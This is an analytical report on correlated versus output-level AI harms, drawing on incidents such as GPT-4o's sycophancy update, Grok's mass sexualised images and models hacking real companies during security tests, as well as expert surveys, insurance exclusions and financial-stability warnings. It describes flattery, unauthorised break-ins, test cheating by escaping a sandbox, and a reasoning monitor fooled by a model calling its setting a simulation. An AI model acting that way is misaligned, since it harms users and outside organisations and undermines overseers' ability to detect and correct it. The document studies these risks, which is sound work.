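OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their replies on several measures and making high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

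OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers' unease.

The user trial was badly suited to detecting the model's flattery, because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause it. Users who like being told they are right may reward flattery in both training and the trial.

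A small trial can also miss rare harms. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to do something seriously harmful. A trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If all of them received the update, it would lead about 5,000 to do something seriously harmful.

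OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The change considerably reduced the effect. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people the update harmed. Restoring the old version may not have solved the wider problem, since staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and the coordinated lawsuits over suicides and delusions concern GPT-4o in general. The update was relatively easy to notice because people could compare the model's replies with those from the week before, which they could not have done if the model had flattered them since its launch.

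### Three million pictures in eleven days

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. A new feature let them alter pictures of real people with a short instruction, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Grok then posted the results publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the more than 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that around 23,000 of those depicted children (MLex, *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days*, 2026). *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million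 or more.

In a sample of that size, chance would rarely move the total of 3 million by more than about 30,000. The figure for children is less precise because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could make it a fifth too high or too low. The classification is a bigger source of doubt. CCDH used an AI tool to identify sexualised images, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that it did not separate altered photographs of real people from pictures that Grok invented from a written description. The number of victims is therefore unknown, since some of the images show nobody real and a single woman may appear in dozens.

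The lower estimate of 6,700 images an hour came from researcher Genevieve Oh's analysis of Grok's posts on one day in early January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That rate would produce about 1.8 million images in 11 days, compared with CCDH's estimate of 3 million. The two estimates cover different periods and may use different definitions of a sexualised image, so they do not necessarily conflict.

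On 9 January, Grok's developer, xAI, restricted the editing of existing images to paying users, but Engadget notes that anyone who paid could still make such images. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people. Several countries banned the chatbot. The response took longer than OpenAI's, and difficulty in detecting the problem doesn't explain why, because the images were public. Each day of delay could have added about 270,000 images, the average daily rate implied by CCDH's estimate.

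Each altered photograph of a real woman is an output-level harm that would hurt her even if Grok had never made another. But the images also shared a cause, because the same permissive feature was available to everyone. Contagion probably contributed too, since users could see and copy each other's requests. Restricting the feature could not delete the copies people had already saved.

### Three companies and one testing firm

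In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. An assessment by Anthropic describes four incidents involving four versions of Claude and seven test runs. Each test required the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target computer. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had deliberately switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests.

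Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, had built all four tests. Meta blamed its case on a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular said this was the "exact same" problem Anthropic had already disclosed, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google's model broke into three companies in May during another Irregular test, and Irregular was also involved in Anthropic's incidents.

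The three companies' incidents seem to have a common cause, but it lies at least partly in the tests. The companies depended on the same testing firm, much as customers depend on the same cloud provider. The disclosures also came closer together than the break-ins did. Anthropic announced its first three cases on 30 July and then found a fourth that dated from January.

It is harder to establish whether the models also share a flaw. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of one incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The test conditions were the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

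The break-ins depended on the test conditions as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers reran parts of that test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5, however, stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

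Outsiders can't use the disclosures to compare the companies, because they don't know how many models had the same opportunity and left other people's systems alone. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and six of those runs led to the incidents it announced. The resulting figure of about one in 23,500 isn't a useful failure rate, since many of the models may never have been connected or had any reason to look outside the test.

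Two other incidents suggest that the misconfiguration doesn't fully explain the behaviour. WUWM (2026) reports that two OpenAI models tried to cheat on a test by breaking out of their closed environment and into Hugging Face, which held the answers. Hugging Face caught them before they succeeded. In another test, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A shared tendency to pursue a task at the expense of outsiders would fit these cases and the earlier experiments in which different companies' models made similar mistakes. But all of these models were undergoing cybersecurity tests, so the incidents are weak evidence about ordinary use, where Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely.

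In the tests, all four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, but they count as one piece of evidence about models in general because the same weights faced the same task each time. An internal research model stopped its attack when it worked out that its target was real. That may have been luck, because it continued in most reruns. A harmful action that each copy takes only 30 per cent of the time becomes likely when a company runs many copies. If ten copies face the same situation, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one takes the action.

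These faults were much harder to notice than GPT-4o's flattery. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

That is reassuring, although a reviewer from the same model family might overlook the same things. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning described the environment as a simulation. An outside investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, should be less exposed to faults that Claude models share.

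### From a bad habit to a lost check

Anthropic accepts that it may unintentionally train a model to have flawed values, and that both the company and the model may be unaware of them. Some writers fear that such a flaw in a widely used model could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive AI catastrophes, which happen suddenly, from accumulative ones. A system far more capable than people seizing control would be decisive. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock it would once have survived.

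A hidden flaw could cause a decisive catastrophe only if many copies acted on it at about the same time and had enough power between them to defeat any response. They might all meet the same trigger, or they might coordinate. The Claude break-ins are not examples of this, since in each run a single copy worked alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what it had done. But they do show that a developer's pre-release tests can miss serious misbehaviour.

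Harm from AI can also accumulate without any single moment of failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to human interests, and people may lose influence without any AI system planning it. This could happen even if every model were different and did what its owner asked. The argument is therefore about dependence on AI in general, and reliance on one model is an additional danger.

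Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, as a conscientious soldier would. People who tried this have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. AI systems could make those soldiers and officials unnecessary.

Whether identical copies weaken this check depends on how likely they are to refuse. Suppose an illegal order fails if more than 100 of the 1,000 soldiers who receive it refuse. If each soldier independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, about 300 refuse and the order almost certainly fails. If 1,000 copies of a model replace the soldiers and all make the same decision, with the same 30 per cent chance of refusing, the order succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If the chance of refusing is only 5 per cent in both cases, the soldiers almost never block the order, while the copies block it 5 per cent of the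 time. A model that nearly always refused would be a much better safeguard than soldiers who rarely do, but it is difficult to know in advance how likely a model is to refuse.

The same applies to opinions. Anthropic warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. The GPT-4o update shows that people can like a harmful change, at least at first. If a model's advice shifted slightly each month for ten years, users would have no recent, clearly different advice to compare it with. The GPT-4o update is only an analogy for this, since a five-day episode cannot show that people would lose control over a decade. Better evidence would come from measuring whether institutions can still overrule or replace the models they use, and whether that ability is shrinking.

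### One repair for every copy

Shared weights also make faults easier to correct. OpenAI reduced the flattery for users everywhere by changing one set of instructions on a Sunday night, faster than anyone could correct a bad habit in millions of human advisers.

Developers can also discover a fault sooner when a model is shared. Suppose a flaw seriously harms one person in every million conversations, and a developer needs ten reports to recognise it. If one model handles a million conversations a day, its developer recognises the flaw after ten days, when it has harmed ten people. Now suppose 100 developers split the same conversations equally, and each has a model with a different flaw of the same severity. Each developer needs 1,000 days to collect ten reports, and the flaws harm 1,000 people in total. If every model is equally likely to have such a flaw, the expected harm is 100 times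 lower with the shared model.

This is a strong argument for central correction when harms arrive one at a time and people recognise them, but it is much weaker for harms that all occur on the first day. It also depends on the company acting on the reports, and in the Grok case the company left a visible problem uncorrected for days.

The ten reports never arrive if nobody recognises the harm. People who enjoy flattery may not complain about it, and a rejected job applicant can't tell that a model was at fault. Even a known fault may be hard to remove. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. The newer models still behaved harmfully in about 30 per cent of the simulated tests.

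Correction also requires a model that does not resist it. Anthropic considers four possibilities:

| | The model has good values | The model has bad values |
|---|---|---|
| It accepts correction | Little is lost | People can prevent a disaster |
| It resists correction | People may avoid a disaster, but only by luck | The result could be catastrophic |

For this reason, Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize accepting human oversight over its other values for now. But training can also fail to produce this disposition. A hidden flaw in it would be worse than most other flaws because it could prevent people from correcting the model.

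The people who control the repair must also be trustworthy and competent. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that always submitted to correction would be only as safe as the people in charge of it. GPT-4o's flattery and the faulty CrowdStrike update both reached users through the same kind of central release that developers use to fix faults.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. After OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, a commentator quoted by Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody can do the same with an open-source model. Most users might gladly replace a model that gives bad medical advice, but people who want help making weapons have good reason to keep a model that provides it. On the other hand, a bad update can't affect people who keep the file they have.

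Correcting a model centrally can also fail because institutions cannot manage without it. Anthropic wants Claude to comply when the company tells it to stop, partly because stopping is rarely harmful. This holds for most chatbot conversations, but stopping may be harmful in a hospital that has cut its staff because a model does their work. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore an earlier version of GPT-4o without disrupting the service, even though it had that version ready.

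Suppose a flaw in a medical model harms 10 patients a day across the hospitals that use it, and the developer needs 30 days to fix it. If the hospitals have too few staff to work without the model, switching it off might harm 50 patients a day. They would do better to leave it running, and the flaw would harm 300 patients before it was fixed. If they had kept enough trained staff that switching it off harmed only 2 patients a day, they could switch it off at once, and 60 patients would be harmed over the 30 days.

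## Expert surveys and forecasts

No AI incident so far has killed a million people or shut down a continent's infrastructure, so incident records can't show which kind of failure is more likely to cause harm on that scale. Researchers have therefore asked AI experts and skilled forecasters what they expect. Two large surveys published in 2026 provide some indirect evidence, although neither included a question comparing individual outputs with correlated failures.

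### A hundred points for each risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts first answered in September 2025. In October and November, they saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

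The survey covered 24 kinds of risk. The experts scored only the risks they knew about, so the number of responses ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against it. "Substantial" harm could mean 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" harm up to a million, and "catastrophic" harm more than a million. The levels also covered other kinds of damage, and according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, a catastrophe could instead be a loss of at least $100 billion, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

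On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the five risks with the highest expected severity, which is the average level of harm on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
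| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers the deliberate use of AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and AI systems that pursue their own goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or countries racing to deploy AI before it is safe.

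The order of these five means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last. Expected severity also differs from expected harm. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, though only the second could kill a million people. Ranking the risks by their chance of catastrophe would change the list. AI that pursues its own goals is not in the top five, yet the experts put its chance of catastrophe at about 17 per cent, which is higher than for false information.

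### Where fraud and overreliance came

Among the top five risks, weapons and false information are closest to output-level harm, and power centralization is closest to shared dependence. These three risks have nearly the same scores. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th of the 24 risks. Fraud, discrimination, lack of robustness and the risks from interacting agents were outside the top five, so none scored above 3.44.

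The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe if governments and companies take cost-effective measures against AI risks. Their estimates stayed above 10 per cent for only five risks. They were 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 per cent for power centralization and for inequality and unemployment. Estimates for every other risk, including fraud, discrimination, overreliance, lack of robustness and interacting agents, were between 5 and 10 per cent. These differences are too small to show that either kind of risk dominates.

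The categories also fit the distinction badly. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines overreliance to include emotional dependence on AI and unsafe use in critical situations, both of which can harm one person regardless of who else uses the system. Power centralization means that the owners of powerful AI gain wealth and control, which could happen even if their systems never failed. Lack of robustness could mean one wrong diagnosis or a fault in every copy of a medical model. The definition of risks from interacting agents includes cascading failures, but also conflict and collusion.

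Overreliance ranked higher, at 8th, when the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, and power centralization second, chosen by 23.5 per cent. All the experts could choose any risk on the list here, including those outside their own fields, which may partly explain the difference.

### A catastrophe made of small losses

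The Delphi question did not require a catastrophe to be a single event. One expert wrote that AI scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", apparently after dividing $100 billion by the survey's five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers who earned $100,000 each lost a year's work, the lost wages would total $100 billion. That loss would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was better off.

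Experts who give a high probability of catastrophe may be thinking of millions of ordinary harms rather than one disaster. We can learn little about tail loss from these estimates unless we know which they meant, and they may not all have interpreted the question the same way.

The figures for separate risks can't be combined into an overall chance either. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If the catastrophes always happened together, the overall chance would be no higher than that of the most likely one, which is 21.5 per cent in the survey. The same event could also count under two risks, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined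 chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) how likely it was that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The questions were part of the ninth wave of the institute's regular survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median answer was 62 per cent among experts, 70 per cent among superforecasters and 35 per cent among the public.

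Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

This forecast does not separate local infrastructure errors from shared ones, so it does not clearly support putting shared dependence first, even though many people rely on the same infrastructure. An AI system that controls one chemical plant could release a gas that kills 50 people, even if nobody else uses that system. A bad update to a widely used model could disrupt hundreds of water companies on the same day. Both would count. A cyberattack could likewise hit one hospital or exploit a flaw in software that thousands of organisations use.

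The financial threshold is also much higher than the death threshold. Even if each death counts as a loss of $10 million, 50 deaths come to $500 million, a two-hundredth of the financial threshold. A very large shared failure might therefore miss the financial threshold, even though a local accident could meet the one for deaths. The faulty CrowdStrike update, for example, cost the largest American companies an estimated $5.4 billion.

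The survey's cybercrime forecasts are more useful for judging expected loss from individual outputs, because many respondents thought that deepfakes and personalised messages would drive future losses. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cybercrime. The median expert forecast for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. If that $24 billion difference recurred every year, it would total more than $100 billion in just over four years, without any single event large enough to count. The institute published no similar forecast for losses from shared outages, so the two kinds of loss can't be compared.

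### When the bigger disaster looks more likely

Experts in the institute's survey also gave a one-in-four chance that the event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Since they gave a 62 per cent chance that it would happen, this implies a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, although their definition required 20,000 times as many deaths.

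Part of the gap may exist because the Delphi study counted losses that build up gradually, as well as damage to democracy and privacy. Its experts may also have been unusually worried, since many volunteered and all scored risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

The kind of average used also affects the result. If 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other 20 put it at 80 per cent, the mean is 20 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. The Delphi study reports means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A single average also hides how much experts disagree. The Delphi experts disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks with no past cases to learn from, such as dangerous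 capabilities and power centralization.

The 95 per cent intervals in the table show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure any bias the experts all share, and asking more experts would not remove it. The experts also read one another's reasons after the first Delphi round, which can correct misunderstandings but makes their later answers less independent.

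New evidence could also have changed the forecasts, since both groups answered before GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network and before the outages of 3 September 2026.

### How much of the danger comes from AI

When Slattery (2026), one of the Delphi study's researchers, announced the results in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If they barely changed, the experts might be blaming AI for existing dangers simply because people now use it in nearly everything. One Delphi expert, for example, wrote that environmental risk was already severe without AI.

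The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely it is that a disaster will kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, both from any cause and from AI. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert puts the chance of such a disaster by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. The median expert attributes about two thirds of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow.

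Some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people who expect the same war could therefore disagree about whether AI caused it. Neither answer would show whether the AI involved was a single weapon or a model that both armies depended on.

### One worry under several headings

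Several comments in the Delphi study describe shared dependence, but they appear under different risks. One expert, commenting on governance failure, worried that reliance on a few large cloud companies could spread a breakdown across many AI systems at once. A comment on lack of robustness described a supplier outage that disables a bank's fraud detection. Another, on competitive dynamics, mentioned correlated AI agents setting off a financial meltdown.

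Experts also counted individual harms under unexpected risk categories. One expert cited the death of Adam Raine, the teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, when scoring competitive dynamics. The expert reasoned that competition for users encourages companies to build chatbots that say whatever keeps people talking.

Splitting a worry in this way can make it look unimportant. Suppose 20 per cent of experts would choose shared failures as a top concern, but the list has no such item and they spread their choices evenly over four others. Concern about shared failures then adds only 5 percentage points to each. Combining risks has the opposite effect. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from national weapons programmes to a lone hacker, so although it ranked first among the experts' concerns, that doesn't show that any one of these risks would have ranked first by itself.

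The list also mixes harms with the conditions that lead to them. Slattery told Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, that competitive dynamics are a risk that creates other risks. Shared dependence is similar, since it does no damage until something fails. An expert who thought this way might score it low as a separate harm but still believe it makes cyberattacks and faulty updates much worse. One expert described interacting agents as more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own.

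Experts in the Delphi study rated cloud and computing companies as the least vulnerable group, with a typical score of 2 out of 5. The study defined vulnerability as how exposed a company is to a risk and how badly the risk would harm it, so the score does not measure how many customers would fail if one of these companies did.

### A question that could separate them

Power centralization is the closest either survey came to asking about concentration, and it mainly concerns who gains wealth and control. Official assessments of finance deal with shared suppliers more directly. Slattery told Burnham that the Delphi results show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen. The results give governments good reason to take both kinds of risk seriously, but not to rank one above the other.

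A future survey could ask forecasters to divide the chance of a $100 billion loss between damage that starts with a single organisation's AI system and a shared fault that makes at least 100 organisations fail on the same day. It could also ask how much smaller the loss would be if those organisations had used different systems. The answers would be opinions, but if the survey also asked about smaller, more frequent losses, researchers could check within a few years which forecasters had been right about those.

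## Insurers and financial authorities

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, unlike experts answering a survey. Insurers' coverage decisions are therefore useful evidence about AI risks, though only about losses they might have to pay for. Financial authorities have less money at stake but can observe many banks at once, and in 2026 several of them warned about AI and correlated failures.

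### Seventy-seven years of premiums

If an insurer has 10,000 business customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error, it expects to pay out $100 million a year. Charging each customer $13,000 a year brings in $130 million. If the errors are independent, claims exceed premiums less than once in 400 years. But if all the customers rely on one model, and a fault in it hits them all in one year out of 100, the insurer owes $10 billion in that year, or about 77 years of premiums.

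The insurer could keep $10 billion in reserve, but the investors who supplied it would want to be paid for the risk. At 5 per cent a year, their return would cost $500 million, or $50,000 per customer, although each customer's expected loss is still only $10,000. Few businesses would pay that much, so correlation can make a risk uninsurable without raising the expected loss.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee that traditional insurance relies on "uncorrelated, diversifiable risk pools" (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). Insurers already cope with some correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes, partly by insuring buildings in different regions. But failures of a widely used AI model have no geographic boundaries, according to a Gallagher Re white paper described in Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*.

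According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kalinich later said that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims caused by one AI provider's error. The remark does not include the size of each claim. A thousand claims of $400,000 each would total $400 million, which he considers bearable, but at $400 million each they would total $400 billion. Linked claims threaten insurers only if their total is large compared with the money insurers have set aside.

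Contracts help explain why one provider's error would reach so many insurers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A company that pays $50,000 a year and loses $1 million can recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI, so it turns to its own insurer for the rest. Copyright claims are an exception because the large providers promise to cover them for their customers.

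### What the exclusions exclude

In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies. WR Berkley's wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that the insurer could therefore refuse a claim merely because somebody asserted that AI was involved. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, AIG told Illinois regulators that claims would probably increase over time, but that it had no plans to use its exclusion.

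Other large insurers followed, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. State regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. An insurer may never use the permission it receives, as AIG's statement shows, so this figure doesn't measure how many policies changed.

Many American insurers build their policies from standard wording supplied by the Insurance Services Office, part of a company called Verisk. In January 2026 three optional Verisk forms took effect:

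- The broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI.
- Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- The last removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a company's products and finished work.

Joe Lam, who helped write the forms, said in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026)). He justified the forms by saying that AI creates exposures nobody had considered before, and that without exclusions some insurers might refuse to cover a business at all.

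The one-page form on personal and advertising injury, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), excludes coverage for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI, whether one customer claims or ten thousand do. An insurer worried only about linked claims could keep covering individual mistakes and cap the total it would pay for claims with the same cause, but it would then have to find out which model each customer used and prove that the claims were connected. A blanket exclusion is much simpler, so the wording doesn't show which risk insurers fear more.

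### A refund of 812 dollars

The cases insurers cite are easier to classify. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million. It alleges that Google's AI-written search summaries falsely stated that the state attorney general was suing the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. In the other well-known case, Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount for a bereaved passenger, and the airline had to honour it. CSIS puts that loss at 812 Canadian dollars.

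Both cases involve harm from individual outputs. The passenger would have had the same claim even if no other company had used a chatbot, and Wolf River's complaint concerns false statements about one business. Neither case involves thousands of companies failing together, which is what Kalinich said insurers could not afford.

These cases still give insurers a reason to retreat, because such losses are hard to price. A false statement by a chatbot might cost a few hundred dollars or more than a hundred million, and insurers have few past claims from which to judge what is typical. Kalinich told the Senate that insurers lacked enough data on deepfakes, false answers from chatbots and faults in robots. They would lack that data even if every AI failure were independent.

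CSIS describes a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, which judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. AI clearly failed on three: the maximum possible loss, where correlation is the main worry; unequal information, since a customer knows far more than its insurer about how it uses AI; and past losses, for which there is no reliable record. Correlation is therefore one of several reasons for the exclusions, and perhaps not the one that affects most claims.

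RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property. It also identified five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across several types of insurance, but these are possible mechanisms rather than recorded claims.

### Cover up to 50 million dollars

Some insurers are selling AI cover that others want to exclude. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, and it now covers up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Armilla covers false answers and poor performance up to $25 million. PYMNTS reports limits as low as $2 million elsewhere in the market. In June 2026, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products, according to CSIS. Ordinary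 policies still cover many AI losses where no exclusion applies, as the law firm Jones Day explains in *“A-Eye” on Coverage*.

AI can therefore be insured. These policies suggest that an insurer can price a particular use of AI if it can inspect the system and agree with the customer on what counts as failure. They provide much less evidence about correlated losses. A $25 million limit protects an insurer against one enormous claim, but if 400 customers with that limit all claimed in full because of one faulty model, the insurer would owe $10 billion. To avoid this, it would have to limit how many of its customers depended on the same model.

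The AI developers whose models many others depend on can buy far less insurance than they want. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Correlated risk is only part of the explanation, because a developer can also face huge claims over its own conduct, such as the copyright case that Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion.

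CSIS wants the US government to pay for the most extreme correlated AI losses, as it already does for terrorism and nuclear accidents. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published on an OECD website, argues that insurers should require customers to test and document their AI systems in return for cover. That should reduce individual companies' mistakes, but it would do less about a flaw in the underlying model that none of the customers' tests detected, so the two proposals mostly address different losses.

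### A bank that uses no AI

Financial authorities worry about failures that spread after the initial damage. If a cyberattack stops a bank's payments, customers may move their money elsewhere, and the bank may have to sell investments quickly to cover the withdrawals. Those sales lower prices, which weakens other banks that hold the same investments. A bank can usually cover a short-term cash shortage by borrowing from other banks, but not if the same attack has hit them too.

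Authorities describe at least three ways in which AI could make many institutions fail together, and they call for different remedies.

| What the institutions share | How they could fail together | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A model, or several that behave alike | They make the same misjudgement or sell at the same moment | Models that err differently, and automatic halts to trading |
| A provider | It stops working or cuts them off | A tested backup that does not rely on that provider |
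| Ordinary software | An attacker uses AI to find a flaw and exploit it everywhere | Faster repairs, barriers inside networks and practised recovery |

Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, discuss the danger of a shared model but add that such sameness predates AI, because risk managers learn the same theories and four suppliers of risk-management systems have more than half the market. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, expects that future flash crashes may come from many AI systems reacting to the same information, much as the traders did in simulated markets. In the real flash crashes that Cecchetti and colleagues mention, prices recovered quickly and few institutions suffered.

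Reliance on one provider is a separate problem. Adrian, of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says the main systemic risk to financial infrastructure is the concentration of critical services among a few cloud, data and model companies. The outages of September 2026 were a mild example, and a bank that lost its fraud checks for several days would have much more serious problems.

The most urgent warnings of 2026 concern attacks on shared software. In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) described cyber risk as "increasingly about correlated failures". Banks run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source programs, so one undiscovered flaw can expose hundreds of them. AI helps attackers find such flaws and use them before the banks fix them. In June, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial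 Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026) argued that the main concern was the speed and number of familiar attacks rather than new kinds of attack.

Banks now have less time to repair a software flaw before attackers use it. CSIS cites an estimate by Gallagher Re that the gap between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A bank that takes a week to test a repair used to be fairly safe during that week, but no longer is. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's whole financial system. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) adds that the repair itself can help attackers, because AI can work backwards from it to the flaw. If banks skip the tests to save time, a faulty repair may itself cause an outage.

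In this case the banks' shared dependence is on software, not AI. A bank that used no AI would be just as exposed as the others, and persuading banks to use a wider variety of AI models would not protect them. The attack would do the same damage if only the attacker had access to the model. By that test it is an output-level harm, which the banks' shared software turns into a correlated failure. The IMF and ESRB warnings about attacks are therefore good evidence that correlation matters, but weak evidence that reliance on the same AI models is the problem.

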